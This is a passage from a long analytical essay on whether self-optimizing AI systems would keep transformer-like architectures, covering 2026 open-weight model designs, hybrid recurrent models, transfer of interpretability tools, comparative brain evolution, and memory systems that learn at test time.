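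The public record is partial because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about how they design their strongest models. Developers of open-weight models release the trained weights, usually with a file that lists the model's parts. Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* compiles the designs of more than a hundred such models, the newest from 23 November 2026. But Raschka (2026) notes in *My Workflow for Understanding LLM Architectures* that technical reports are often less thorough than they used to be.

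### From GPT-2 to the models of 2026

GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 1.5 billion weights and a fully public design. The table compares its parts, as listed in the *LLM Architecture Gallery*, with later design choices.

| Component | GPT-2 XL | Common in 2025 and 2026 | Less common, mostly 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position encoding | Learned vector for each position | Rotation of queries and keys (RoPE) | None in some or all attention layers |
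| Normalization | LayerNorm | RMSNorm, often on queries and keys too | Updates scaled to a fixed length |
| Feedforward layers | One block with a simple activation | Gated block; many experts in large models | Experts that work on a compressed signal |
| Keys and values | Separate for every head | Shared by groups of heads, or compressed | Shared between layers, or merged across tokens |
| Reach of attention | All earlier tokens | All earlier tokens, or a short window in most layers | A few thousand selected tokens |
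| Skip connections | One stream | One stream | Four mixed streams, or a weighted choice of earlier layers |
| Order of layers | Each runs once | Each runs once | Middle layers run two or three times |
| Memory per token | 300 KiB | Often 70 to 250 KiB | As little as 890 bytes |

Some of these changes swap one part for a close substitute. GPT-2 XL had a learned vector for each of 1,024 positions, and so none for position 1,025. RoPE rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. For a query of two numbers at position m and a key at position n, the relevance score becomes

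score = |q| |k| cos(φ + (m − n)θ)

where φ is the angle between them before rotation and θ is the rotation per position. The score depends on how far apart the tokens are, not on where they stand in the text. RMSNorm is a simplification. Given the signal (1, 3), LayerNorm subtracts the mean and returns (−1, 1), while RMSNorm only divides by the root mean square and returns about (0.45, 1.34).

Mixtures of experts changed the proportions of the network more. Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only 104 billion of them for each token, because its router picks 16 of 896 experts.

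The largest change concerns the stored keys and values, known as the KV cache. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, each of which stores a key and a value of 1,600 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, that makes

48 × 2 × 1,600 × 2 = 307,200 bytes, or 300 KiB

In most current models, several attention heads share one set of keys and values. IBM's Granite 4.1 has 32 query heads but only eight sets, which cuts the cache to a quarter. Latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, instead stores one short list of numbers per token and layer, from which every head derives its keys and values. The models in Moonshot's K2 series store about 576 numbers per token and layer, compared with 3,200 in GPT-2 XL.

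*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek, 2026) goes much further. The model merges neighboring tokens into single entries and lets layers share them. Some layers compute their own compressed entries and select the most relevant ones for each token. Others reuse an earlier layer's entries but make their own selection, and the rest reuse the selection too. Each layer keeps its own queries and its own exact record of the most recent tokens. The upper 20 of the model's 40 layers take their long-range keys and values from the output of layer 20. Most prompt tokens can therefore skip the upper half, so the model uses 8 billion weights per token when reading a prompt and 16 billion when writing.

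The long-range cache takes up 890 bytes per token. A text of 1,048,576 tokens therefore needs less than a gigabyte, while a cache like GPT-2 XL's would need 322 gigabytes. Part of the saving comes from storing numbers in about four bits instead of sixteen. Raschka estimates that at sixteen bits the cache would take up 3.125 KiB per token, which is still only 1/96 as much as GPT-2 XL's.

### What the new parts are for

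RMSNorm and the extra normalization of queries and keys fit Pope's view that most advances help gradient descent. Compressed caches, shared selections and split stacks don't fit it, because they are elaborate and designed to make a trained model cheaper to run. DeepSeek attributes them to the rise of AI agents, which give models very long inputs. The argument about trainability left out running costs, which now drive much of the change.

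The new skip connections do serve training, but in a more complicated way. DeepSeek's models carry n parallel streams of the signal (four in this case) and update them by

X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l f(A_l X_l)

A mixes the streams into one input for the block f, C distributes the block's output among the streams, and B mixes the streams with one another. The network computes all three from the current token. With one stream and A, B and C all equal to 1, the formula reduces to the ordinary x + f(x). With several streams, the gradient's direct path runs through a product of B matrices, which could vanish or explode. DeepSeek therefore restricted B in the original version to keep the signal's strength steady. Moonshot changed the same part differently in Kimi K3, where each layer can take its input selectively from earlier layers' outputs. A standard transformer adds all of those outputs with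 equal weight.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also has lookup tables with 196 billion weights, called Engram, which the model indexes by the last two, three or four tokens. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) tested an earlier version of Engram by comparing a 27-billion-weight model that has the tables with a mixture-of-experts model of about the same size and the same computation per token. The model with tables did better on long texts. It did so even at an earlier point in training, when its loss only equaled the other model's final loss, so easier training alone can't readily explain the advantage.

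It is less clear how much these parts improve a model's answers. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash matches the base version of a DeepSeek model with three times as many weights, but DeepSeek partly credits better training data. Moonshot estimated that Kimi K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, but that figure also includes gains from better data and training methods.

### Hybrids

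Some of the largest open models are now hybrids, in which most layers are recurrent and the rest use attention. As recently as mid-2023, the writer Gwern reviewed years of work on more efficient attention and concluded that no variant had replaced standard transformers beyond a few niches.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Weights | Recurrent layers | Attention layers | Ratio | Cache per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
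| Qwen3.5 | February | 397 billion | 45 Gated DeltaNet | 15 | 3:1 | 30 KiB |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June | 550 billion | 48 Mamba-2 | 12 | 4:1 | 12 KiB |
| Kimi K3 | July | 2.8 trillion | 69 Kimi Delta Attention | 24 | About 3:1 | 27 KiB |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | August | 320 billion | 34 Kimi Delta Attention | 11 | About 3:1 | 11.7 KiB |
| Ling 3.1 Flash | October | 560 billion | 63 Kimi Delta Attention | 9 | 7:1 | 10.1 KiB |
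| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November | 2.8 trillion | 69 Kimi Delta Attention | 24 | About 3:1 | 33 KiB |
| Olala v1.0 Mini | November | 6.8 billion | 29 Mamba-3 | 7 | About 4:1 | 15.3 KiB |

Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* covers 138 entries in a gallery of language models. Of these, 23 have linear-attention layers and nine have Mamba or similar recurrent layers, for a total of 23%. Only one entry has no attention at all. These figures are not shares of the whole field, since Raschka picks the models and counts several descendants of the same model separately.

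Alibaba, NVIDIA and Moonshot chose different recurrent layers but similar proportions, and none removed attention entirely. A memory of fixed size can't hold every detail of a long text, so a few attention layers are worth the extra computation. These hybrids look like a cluster in Pope's sense. They are close to the transformer if distance is measured by the number of edits, because their layers still alternate with feedforward blocks and add their output to a shared signal. They are further away if it is measured by what the layers compute, because three quarters or more of their sequence layers are recurrent networks, the kind of design that the transformer replaced.

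Other designs also work well. In the fall of 2026, DeepSeek, Mistral and Tencent released models of 552 billion to a trillion weights that keep attention in every layer and make it more efficient by compression or selection. Mistral Large 4, for example, selects 2,048 tokens from a text of up to about a million. Developers who take this approach disagree about whether to use very heavy compression. In April, DeepSeek-V4-Flash used it in 20 of its 43 layers. DeepSeek dropped that type of layer in September, but in November Baidu released a model that has it in 37 of 43 layers.

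### How quickly one family changes

The GLM models of the Chinese company Z.ai show how often a human team revises a design. GLM-5, released in February 2026, has 78 layers of latent attention, each of which selects the tokens it reads. GLM-5.1 kept that architecture in April. In June, GLM-5.2 let groups of layers share one selection. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model released in August, replaced about three quarters of the attention layers with recurrent ones and carried four streams between layers. GLM-5.4, released in November, again has 78 layers, all with attention, but runs layers 27 to 54 twice, so each token passes through 106 layers.

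The family changed architecture three or four times in nine months but stayed within a narrow range of designs, and the last version is closer to the first than the one before it was. Other models from the same period had almost no architectural changes. In October, a new 33-billion-weight model still followed the plain design of Meta's Llama models, and a German-English model from July reused an NVIDIA design unaltered.

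Running layers more than once has spread quickly. At least four open models released between July and November do it, including one from NVIDIA. Chen and colleagues' agents found the same technique when they had to use fewer weights, so agents and human developers can arrive at similar designs under similar constraints.

Some developers now change the architecture of models they have already trained. Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro from Kimi K3's weights, converting all 24 attention layers to selective attention during further training. MIT Technology Review's *These startups are chasing the next big thing in LLMs* (2026) describes a larger conversion, in which the startup Manifest AI replaced the attention in an existing coding model with a rolling summary of the text. Manifest AI reports that such conversions need minimal retraining.

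Conversion matters for the slow-change claim because it removes much of the cost of training each new architecture from scratch, a cost that would otherwise limit how often a system could redesign itself. But it works only as long as the old weights remain useful in the new design, which probably favors small steps over large ones.

### Challengers to the transformer

Publicly known designs that differ more from the transformer are still much smaller. The only model in the gallery without attention, xLSTM, is based on the LSTM and has 7 billion weights, 1/400 as many as Kimi K3.

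Diffusion language models start from random words and revise whole blocks of text at once, instead of adding one token after another. MIT Technology Review reports that Mercury 2, a diffusion model from the startup Inception, performs about as well as some of OpenAI's GPT-4 models from 2023 and is ten times faster. Google has built a prototype called Diffusion Gemma. Inception's models still contain a large transformer, so their architecture has changed much less than their speed and the way they generate text.

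The startup Pathway replaces attention with a state space, a compressed internal summary that the model keeps updating, so that it can reason without writing out words. Its Dragon Hatchling model solved more than 97% of over 250,000 hard sudoku puzzles, while several leading language models solved none. Pathway's chief executive concedes that an ordinary language model could write a program to solve them. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* (2026) covers the successor, BDH-CQ, which Pathway tested on the 2019 version of the ARC-AGI visual puzzles. The researchers estimate that it costs as little as one-eleventh as much to run as a leading OpenAI model. Sudoku and visual puzzles suit this approach, and neither result shows how well it would handle the wide range of tasks people give language models.

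Liquid AI comes closest to the situation Pope and Cannell had in mind, because it uses an AI system to help design its models. That system tries combinations of attention, convolutions and the company's own layers. According to MIT Technology Review, it arrived at models with 20% transformer layers. In Raschka's entries for the released models, attention makes up 6 of 24 layers in one model from May 2026, 6 of 16 in another, and 11 of 24 in LFM3, from October. The share differs between sizes and generations, but all these models combine short convolutions with attention. The automated search has so far stayed within one family of designs, even though it had several kinds of layer to combine.

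### Chips, software and habit

Good designs might resemble one another for reasons other than quality. Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can win because it suits the chips and software of its time, even if a better idea exists. Chips suitable for neural networks took decades to arrive. TheSequence's *Beyond Transformer* (2026) applies the argument to the transformer, whose computations are easy to spread across graphics chips.

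DeepSeek's account of its choices supports Hooker in several places. The four-stream skip connection originally made the chip read the same signal several times, because the coefficients A had to be ready before mixing could start. DeepSeek now uses the coefficients from the previous block:

X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l f(A_{l−1} X_l)

The chip can then do everything in one pass, which reduces the count of numbers it moves from (4n + 4)d to (2n + 2)d for n streams of width d. With four streams, the count falls from 20d to 10d. The change doesn't improve the model's answers, but it hardly worsens them either. DeepSeek also removed a small convolution from the lookup memory because the gain didn't justify the extra complexity in its serving software. For one part of the cache, it chose a number format that many chips support, although other formats were more accurate in its tests.

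The choice of optimizer also affects architecture. DeepSeek replaced a convolution in its image encoder with a plain matrix multiplication so that the Muon optimizer could train it. This is the mechanism behind Pope's argument that designs drift toward whatever the training method handles well.

All of these are small changes. Chips and software explain many details of DeepSeek's model, but they have also pushed designs away from the original transformer. Long inputs filled the chips' memory, so developers added compressed caches and recurrent layers. Researchers can also adapt a rival architecture to the hardware. Tri Dao and Albert Gu designed Mamba-2 in 2024 so that most of its computation is matrix multiplication, which these chips do fastest. NVIDIA now uses Mamba-2 in its largest hybrid model.

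Copying may explain the similarity better than chips do. *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (Kaznatcheev and Kording, 2022) treats the field as a population in which algorithms vary, pass on traits and survive at different rates. On that view, two models can resemble each other because they share an ancestor, as related animals do, and the resemblance is then weak evidence about whether other designs would work. Copying is common in the gallery. Fourteen entries use DeepSeek's method of selecting tokens, including models from Z.ai, Tencent, Mistral, Baidu and Moonshot. Moonshot's recurrent layer appears in models from Ant Group, Z.ai and the Korean company Upstage.

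So the agreement among these models is much weaker evidence for their shared design than the same number of independent discoveries would be. It is still some evidence, since companies copy what performs well and a bad choice at this scale is expensive. But nobody has spent comparable sums on a design outside the family. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has blamed this on the success of scaling. *The Post-Transformer Era* quotes him as saying that "everyone started to do the same thing".

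Companies may soon explore designs that differ more from current ones. According to Huxiu's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026), Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, left Google in June 2026 to lead architecture research at OpenAI. If that work leads to a very different design, outsiders might not learn of it for some time.

A self-optimizing system would still run on existing chips, but it would not have to keep all of today's design habits. Kaznatcheev and Kording point to inventions that let one part of a design change without breaking the others. With software that calculates gradients automatically, for example, a researcher can alter a network without working out new formulas for training it. An AI system that could rewrite its own training and serving software would remove more of these obstacles, making designs far from today's easier to try.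 That possibility supports Cannell's view, since part of what keeps today's designs similar would disappear.

### Whether interpretability tools carry over

The original dispute was about whether people could still understand self-optimizing systems, and Pope had a reason for optimism that doesn't depend on architectures changing slowly. The parts of a network have to share their results and coordinate how they change during training. The more varied the parts are, the more they need a common format, which the network must also turn into words at its output. Pope inferred that the same output step should be usable for interpreting signals elsewhere in the network.

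Some evidence already supported this in 2021. Researchers had taken the final step of a transformer, which converts the signal into words, and applied it to the signals between earlier layers, obtaining readable guesses. Others had edited the neurons tied to the capital of France by subtracting the input vector for "Paris" from the stored content and adding the one for "London". The model then often named London instead.

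Cannell doubted that readable inputs and outputs imply much about a system's internals. Computers from the 1950s and from 2021 both exchange readable text with their users, but the newer ones are far harder to understand in depth. Pope also suggested training a model so that smaller models of various architectures could easily learn its internal signals. Cannell expected this to reduce capability somewhat, and noted that the brain regions most involved in teaching other regions were among the last that neuroscientists understood.

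Paulo, Marshall and Belrose have since tested three interpretability tools from transformers on two recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV, in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024). One tool steers a model by adding a vector to its internal signal, one reads its prediction as it develops layer by layer, and one recovers what a model knows after it has been trained to give false answers. Most of the tools worked, and researchers could also steer the models in a new way, through their recurrent memory.

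In *Towards Universality* (2024), Wang and colleagues compared the features inside Mamba and a transformer, using a method that splits a network's activity into many simpler patterns. Most features in one model had a close match in the other. The circuits that continue a repeated sequence were also similar in structure, except that Mamba stored a token's information one position later. The result suggests that a network's representations depend less on its architecture than one might expect. However, both models were small and had learned from similar text, so larger differences could still appear at scale.

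Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) found that transformers and recurrent models retrieve facts from a text by a similar two-step process, in which some heads collect information and others pass it on. In hybrids, which combine attention and recurrent layers, the attention layers took over the second step. An analyst studying a hybrid can therefore look for this process, but has to find out which kind of layer performs each step.

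Other tools depend on parts that developers have changed. A method that uses attention scores covers only 24 of Kimi K3's 93 layers and 9 of 72 in Ling 3.1 Flash. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one score can refer to several merged tokens. The split between its lower and upper layers also affects a common experiment, in which researchers alter a token's signal at some layer and observe the later effects. In an ordinary transformer, a change at layer 30 alters the keys and values that all later tokens can use in the layers above. In DeepSeek's design, the upper layers take their long-range keys and values from layer 20, so the same change can reach later tokens in those layers only through the short local window. Researchers can still run the experiment, but a weak effect no longer means that the information was unimportant.

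People can read the steps that many models write before answering, though these are an imperfect guide to the model's reasoning. A model that reasons in internal states, like Pathway's, leaves no such text, so people would lose another tool for understanding it. In this respect, Pathway's model is further from a standard transformer than Kimi K3 is, even though Kimi K3 has replaced most of its attention layers.

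## What brain architecture across species shows

The language models compared so far share software, chips and predecessors, so their similarity is weak evidence about which designs work. Animal brains developed independently of all three. Pope called the small variation in brain architecture across species "a major hint" that self-optimizing systems would change slowly. Pope was largely right about mammals, but much of the similarity comes from shared ancestry, and brains face limits that simulated networks don't.

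### Evolution as an architecture search

Pope's remark relies on an analogy between evolution and architecture search. Mutation produces variants of an inherited plan for building a brain, and variants that help animals reproduce become more common. The score in this search is the number of surviving offspring, and in vertebrates the search has run for about 500 million years. If it stayed near a few plans for that long, perhaps only a few plans work well, and machines that search for better designs would also stay near a few.

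However, evolution is a restricted search. Every intermediate version has to survive and reproduce, so a harmful change rarely spreads, even if a later change would have made it useful. The hill-climbing agent that reverted every unsuccessful edit to its image network had the same limitation.

### What varies among mammals

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons and a human brain about 86 billion. Despite such differences, *The grammar of mammalian brain capacity* (2016) reports that the size of almost every part follows from the size of the whole brain. The relationship is a power law:

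P = a · Bᵇ

In the scaling rule P = aB^b, P is the size of a brain part, B is the size of the whole brain, and a and b are constants for that part. Suppose b is 1.1 for one part and 0.8 for another. An elephant's brain has about 10,000 times the volume of a mouse's, so the ratio of the first part to the second would be 10,000^0.3, or about 16, times larger in the elephant. The two brains would have very different proportions even though they follow the same rule.

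*Brain scaling and diversity in musteloids* (2026) examined the brain cavities of weasels, otters, raccoons and their relatives. In a regression that accounted for how closely the species are related, size alone explained 83% to 98% of the variation in the relative surface areas of the neocortex, the outer layer that handles perception and reasoning in mammals, and of an older area involved in smell.

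A rule can explain most of the variation in brain structure and still miss meaningful differences. If brain sizes are spread evenly over four orders of magnitude, a rule can explain 98% of the variation in the logarithm of a part's size even when its predictions are typically off by 40%. According to *Understanding brain networks and brain organization* (2014), the human neocortex is 24% larger than expected for a primate with a brain of our size, while the frontal lobe is about as large as expected.

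Brain structure also varies with lifestyle. In a study of 182 species, Imam and colleagues (2026) found that the neocortex and the limbic system, a network of older regions involved in smell, emotion and memory, vary in opposite directions. Georgia Tech's *The Myth of the ‘Lizard Brain’ and the Real Trade-Off* contrasts the armadillo, which relies on scent and has a large limbic system, with the squirrel monkey, which relies on sight and has a dominant neocortex. Mammalian brains thus differ a great deal, but mostly along a few dimensions.

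The layers of the neocortex vary even less across species than its size does. *Comparative transcriptomics reveals differences in cortical cell type organization* (Gorzek and Trachtenberg, 2026) compared the visual cortex of mice with that of opossums, which are marsupials, by measuring which genes were active in individual cells. Both animals have broadly the same layers. But neurons in the upper layers differ more from similar types in the lower layers in mice than in opossums, and mice have relatively fewer of one kind of inhibitory neuron.

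*Beyond scaling* (Wack, 2026) disputes that mammals share one brain architecture. It proposes that rodents, primates, humans and cetaceans have four different ones, distinguished by how they generate and pass on feedback signals. This is one researcher's theoretical proposal, and it groups brains by what they compute, whereas the size studies measure anatomy. The two descriptions could both be accurate, much as linear attention is a small edit to a transformer but computes something quite different.

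### Why shared ancestry is weak evidence

Humans and squirrels, the two species in Pope's example, share an ancestor that lived less than 100 million years ago and already had a neocortex. Both species could have kept this inherited brain plan even if many other plans would work as well.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose K designs work equally well, and s is the probability that two species have both kept their ancestor's design. If they haven't, assume that they match only by chance, with probability 1/K. Then

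probability of a match = s + (1 − s)/K

A match between two species' brain designs is strong evidence that few designs work only if the species evolved them independently, which is called convergent evolution. Let K be the number of designs that work, and s the probability that both species have the same design because they inherited it from a common ancestor. If s is 0.95, the probability of a match is 0.975 when K is 2 and 0.951 when K is 100, so a match is almost no evidence about K. If the species evolved their designs independently, s is 0 and the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01, which makes a match 50 times as likely when only two designs work.

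The brain's crossed wiring shows how an inherited design can persist without being the best one. The right side of the human brain controls the left side of the body. *Why is the right side of the brain responsible for the left* (Wang, 2026) traces this arrangement through living vertebrates and concludes that many crossed circuits existed before the neocortex did. By adopting the same arrangement, the neocortex could connect to those circuits without rewiring them. On this hypothesis, crossed wiring persists because other parts already depend on it, and an uncrossed brain might work just as well.

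*Cortical territories compete in developmental space race* (Barker, 2026) describes two competing genetic programs that divide the developing cortex between sensory areas and areas for more abstract thought. Researchers found both programs in mice, macaques and humans, which probably inherited them from a common ancestor.

### Whether birds and mammals found the same circuit

Birds allow a better test because their last common ancestor with mammals lived about 320 million years ago and had no neocortex. Both groups inherited the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. Part of it became the six-layered neocortex in mammals, while in birds a large part became the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR), which consists of clusters of neurons.

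In the 1960s Harvey Karten mapped the connections in bird brains and found that they resembled those of the mammalian neocortex. In both, a signal passes from neurons that receive sensory input to neurons that integrate it, and then to neurons that send the result out of the pallium. Karten concluded that birds and mammals had inherited this circuit from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later compared embryos, found that the bird and mammal structures grow from different areas of the pallium, and concluded that they had evolved separately.

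In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025) studied how these circuits form. They injected embryos with a chemical that marks newly forming neurons, then checked where the marked neurons ended up in the circuit. They also compared gene activity in individual cells. Apart from the route of the signal, the mouse and chick circuits differed in most respects.

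| Feature | Mouse neocortex | Chick DVR |
|---|---|---|
| Route of the signal | Input, integration, output | Input, integration, output |
| Arrangement | Layers | Clusters |
| Origin in the embryo | Upper (dorsal) pallium | Lower (ventral) pallium |
| Earliest neurons | Mostly in the deep layers | Receive input |
| Latest neurons | Integrate signals | Lie outside the circuit |
| Stem cells | One can produce every excitatory type in the circuit | At least two, in different places, are necessary |
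| Inhibitory neurons | Similar to the chick's | Similar to the mouse's |
| Excitatory neurons | Mostly unlike the chick's | Mostly unlike the mouse's |

In geckos, the upper circuit forms in the same order as the mouse's, and the lower circuit forms like the chick's DVR. Earlier work with the same marking technique found that the cerebellum develops in the same order across these groups. The technique can therefore detect a shared program where one exists, which makes the differences in the pallium more convincing.

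The team also simulated both circuits as random networks, adding neurons at the rates they had inferred for each species. Both networks developed similar spontaneous activity, so two ways of building the circuit can lead to similar behavior. The simulation didn't test other circuit plans, so it doesn't show that few others could do the same.

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues favor convergence but concede that their methods can't rule out a shared origin. The ancestor might already have had the circuit, and the way the circuit develops might have changed since. Two other studies from February 2025 also found similar inhibitory neurons. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* reports that most excitatory neurons outside the hippocampal regions have diverged, and that two parts of the bird pallium with different embryonic origins become more alike late in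 development. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* compares the DNA sequences that switch genes on and off. One group of excitatory neurons in birds closely matched the deep-layer neurons of mammals, which suggests some shared inheritance.

Specialists still disagree about whether the circuit evolved twice. In Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), Maria Tosches says that Puelles was right, while Onur Güntürkün considers the results closer to Karten's ideas. If the circuit evolved twice, it did so from shared parts, including the same inhibitory neurons and similar input from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals. The value of s in the simple model is therefore lower than for humans and squirrels but still above 0. The match is evidence for Pope's cluster claim, but weaker evidence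 than a match between designs with nothing in common would be.

### What the similarity consists of

The circuits converge more clearly in what they do than in how they are laid out. *Conscious birds* describes layers and columns in the bird pallium, which researchers found by tracing the direction of nerve fibers with polarized light. But this cortex-like structure occurs only in the sensory areas. Since birds can plan, count and use tools, complex thought doesn't seem to require a layered cortex throughout.

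*Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* lists four features that birds and mammals evolved separately and that may be hard to replace: many neurons in the areas that combine information, a region like the prefrontal cortex, a dense supply of dopamine to those areas, and activity that can support working memory. Many wiring plans could meet these broad requirements.

In an experiment, two carrion crows watched moving dots and pecked to show whether most were drifting left or right. idw's *Krähen entscheiden doppelt so schnell wie Menschen und Affen* (2026) reports an average response time of 235 milliseconds, about half that of humans and monkeys. In a brain region that functions like the prefrontal cortex, activity began to differ between the two directions after about 70 milliseconds. The activity then built up until it reached a threshold and the crow responded, which is also how standard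 models describe primate decisions.

Andreas Nieder, one of the researchers, suggests in Live Science's *Crows may make lightning-fast decisions, sometimes twice as fast as humans* that evolution may have found similar solutions independently. But the task may explain much of the similarity. Adding up noisy evidence until it is strong enough is an efficient way to make such a choice, so very different architectures could learn to do it.

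For the first half of the 20th century, anatomists judged bird brains by their layout. They saw no neocortex and wrongly concluded that bird behavior was mostly reflexive. But Nieder's team used a task and a model from primate research, and both worked on crows. Interpretability methods based on what a system does may therefore carry over to new architectures better than methods based on where its parts are.

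### The octopus

Octopuses show that a capable brain can have a very different layout. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, and its central brain surrounds its esophagus. Octopuses can still solve puzzles, unscrew jar lids and escape from tanks. Quanta Magazine notes that their cognitive structures look nothing like ours, except that both are made of neurons. Tosches sees "limited degrees of freedom" for building an intelligent brain in vertebrates, but "a wild west" in other animals.

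This weakens the argument that the vertebrate plan is common because little else works. Pope's handful of clusters could include an octopus cluster, since Pope allowed different designs for different domains. But complex brains have evolved independently only a few times, with different layouts, and that is too few cases to tell whether few or many basic plans would work. These feats also don't show that an octopus brain could match a primate's on the same tasks.

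### Limits that simulated networks escape

The fixed volume that Cannell mentioned in reply to Pope severely limits a brain's wiring. Suppose that each of N neurons connects to a fixed share of the others. The number of connections then grows as N², and their average length grows with the width of the brain, or V^(1/3) for a brain of volume V. If wires of constant thickness fill most of the brain, then

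V ∝ N² · V^(1/3), so V ∝ N³

A brain with ten times as many neurons would need a thousand times the volume if it kept the same pattern of connections. Large brains avoid this by keeping most connections short and linking each neuron to a smaller share of the others. Neurons that work together therefore tend to be close together. Cannell attributed the brain's specialized regions to this pressure to limit wiring, and noted that networks on ordinary computers don't currently face it. This weakens Pope's expectation that self-optimizing systems would develop such regions. Cannell acknowledged that brain-like chips or stronger pressure to use few connections could change this.

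Slow signals also restrict brains. If a neuron takes about 10 milliseconds to respond, a crow that answers in 235 milliseconds has time for only about 23 sequential steps. A computer chip can do hundreds of millions in that time, so designs that depend on long sequences of calculations are practical for machines even where they would be too slow for an animal.

*Towards comparative theoretical neuroanatomy of the cerebral cortex* argues that the cortex balances conflicting constraints. If so, mammalian brains may be similar because they all face the same constraints, and machines under different constraints may end up with different designs. But computers also face constraints on communication. Wack compares the growing burden of long-range wiring in large brains with the energy AI systems use to move data.

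Looser limits make more designs possible, but the best designs won't necessarily be more varied. Mammals with limited space for brain tissue have to favor either smell or sight, and Chen and colleagues' agents also arrived at different designs when they had to save different resources. A machine with room for both senses might need only one design.

### Change within a lifetime

Cannell also raised the quick changes inside a single brain, which come mainly from learning. Learning strengthens and weakens connections between neurons, and it can add or remove them. Early in development, input from the thalamus also helps determine which parts of the cortex become sensory areas.

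These changes follow inherited rules that differ little between mammals. A fixed plan can therefore include rules for rewiring, as it does in some artificial networks. An analyst who knew only the plan would not know which connections a particular brain had formed.

### What the analogy can support

We can learn little from common descent about how many designs work, but it may help us predict what a self-optimizing system would do. If a system started as a transformer and improved itself step by step, the transformer would be its ancestor. The system's parts would depend on one another, as the neocortex depends on older crossed circuits, so it might stay near the transformer even if better designs existed.

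This reason for staying near existing designs weakens if the system can avoid evolution's restrictions. Software can change many parts at once, and a system could keep its old version running while it tests the new one. It could also return to an abandoned design, which an animal lineage can hardly do. Cannell's reply therefore shows that machines could change their architecture more than brains have, but not that they would find better designs.

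Brains are an even poorer guide to how fast AI architectures will change. A mouse takes about ten weeks to produce the next generation, while some of the agents described earlier judged a new design after ten minutes of training. Even if the neocortex has kept its layers for a very long time, we can't infer from that how many days or years a self-optimizing system would keep its architecture.

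## Systems that change their own structure or learning rules

Existing self-modifying systems are more direct evidence than brains of how often a machine might redesign itself. Researchers have built many since the 1990s, and most constantly change their stored information or settings but not their architecture.

The table lists what such systems can change, roughly from most to least frequently changed, with the program around the model last.

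| What changes | How often | Does the architecture change? |
|---|---|---|
| The route a token takes through the network | Every token | No |
| Fast weights, which a layer rewrites as it reads | Every token or block of tokens | No |
| Ordinary weights | Every training step, and in a few systems during use | No |
| The number of layers, units or connections | Occasionally, between stretches of training | Yes |
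| The learning rule | Usually once, after a long search | No |
| The program that calls the model | Every few hours in one experiment | No |

Cannell's forecast concerned the architecture and the learning rule, so changes to the other parts would not fulfill it, however frequent they are.

### Contents that change with every token

Routing changes with each token. In a mixture-of-experts layer, the router gives each expert E_i a share g_i for the current token x, keeps the few largest shares and computes

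y = Σ g_i E_i(x)

Kimi K3's router can choose among about 7 × 10³³ combinations of experts, but all of them belong to one architecture.

Fast weights, such as DeltaNet's memory matrix, are weights that a network rewrites while it processes an input. Some of the largest open models already use them. For example, 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers have a memory of this type. Test-time training extends the idea by continuing to train part of a model on the text it is processing.

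Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, describe a memory M that learns in this way to return a token's value v when it receives the token's key k. Its error is ℓ = |M(k) − v|². The gradient of this error is large when the memory predicts the value badly, so surprising tokens change the memory most. The update has two steps:

S_t = η_t S_{t−1} − θ_t ∇ℓ

M_t = (1 − α_t) M_{t−1} + S_t

Here θ is the step size, η determines how much of the previous update carries over, and α determines how much the memory forgets.

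Titans can use a memory with several layers, but a two-by-two matrix is enough to show the arithmetic. For a matrix, the gradient is 2(Mk − v)kᵀ. The example uses θ = 0.25, η = 0.5 and α = 0.1, and starts with an empty memory. In the matrices below, a semicolon separates the two rows.

The first token has the key (1, 0) and the value (4, 2). The memory returns (0, 0), so the gradient is [−8 0; −4 0] and the update gives

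M₁ = S₁ = [2 0; 1 0]

For the first key, the memory now returns (2, 1), which is half of the correct value. The second token has the key (0, 1) and the value (0, 8). Its own contribution to the update is [0 0; 0 4], and half of the previous update carries over:

S₂ = [1 0; 0.5 0] + [0 0; 0 4] = [1 0; 0.5 4]

M₂ = 0.9 M₁ + S₂ = [2.8 0; 1.4 4]

The memory now returns (0, 4) for the second key. For the first key it returns (2.8, 1.4), closer to the correct value than before, because part of the earlier correction carried over. The second token changed three of the four numbers in the memory, but the two formulas stayed the same. In the full system, weights that stay fixed after training also compute new values of η, θ and α for each token.

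Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni tested models with up to 760 million weights and reported that the models outperformed transformers with the same attention window and could handle texts of more than 2 million tokens. However, *Titans Revisited* (2025) found the results difficult to reproduce because the original paper came without code and left several design choices unclear.

The model in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) keeps learning to predict the next token of the text it is reading, instead of training on a separate key-value task. This compresses the text into its weights. With 3 billion weights, the model's error changed with text length in the same way as a full-attention transformer's, unlike that of Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet. It was also 2.7 times as fast as full attention on texts of 128,000 tokens.

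The paper treats handling long texts as a problem of continual learning rather than architecture design. A model that can adapt by changing its weights has less need for a new architecture, which is a reason Pope did not give to expect slow architectural change.

### Memories that adjust their own learning

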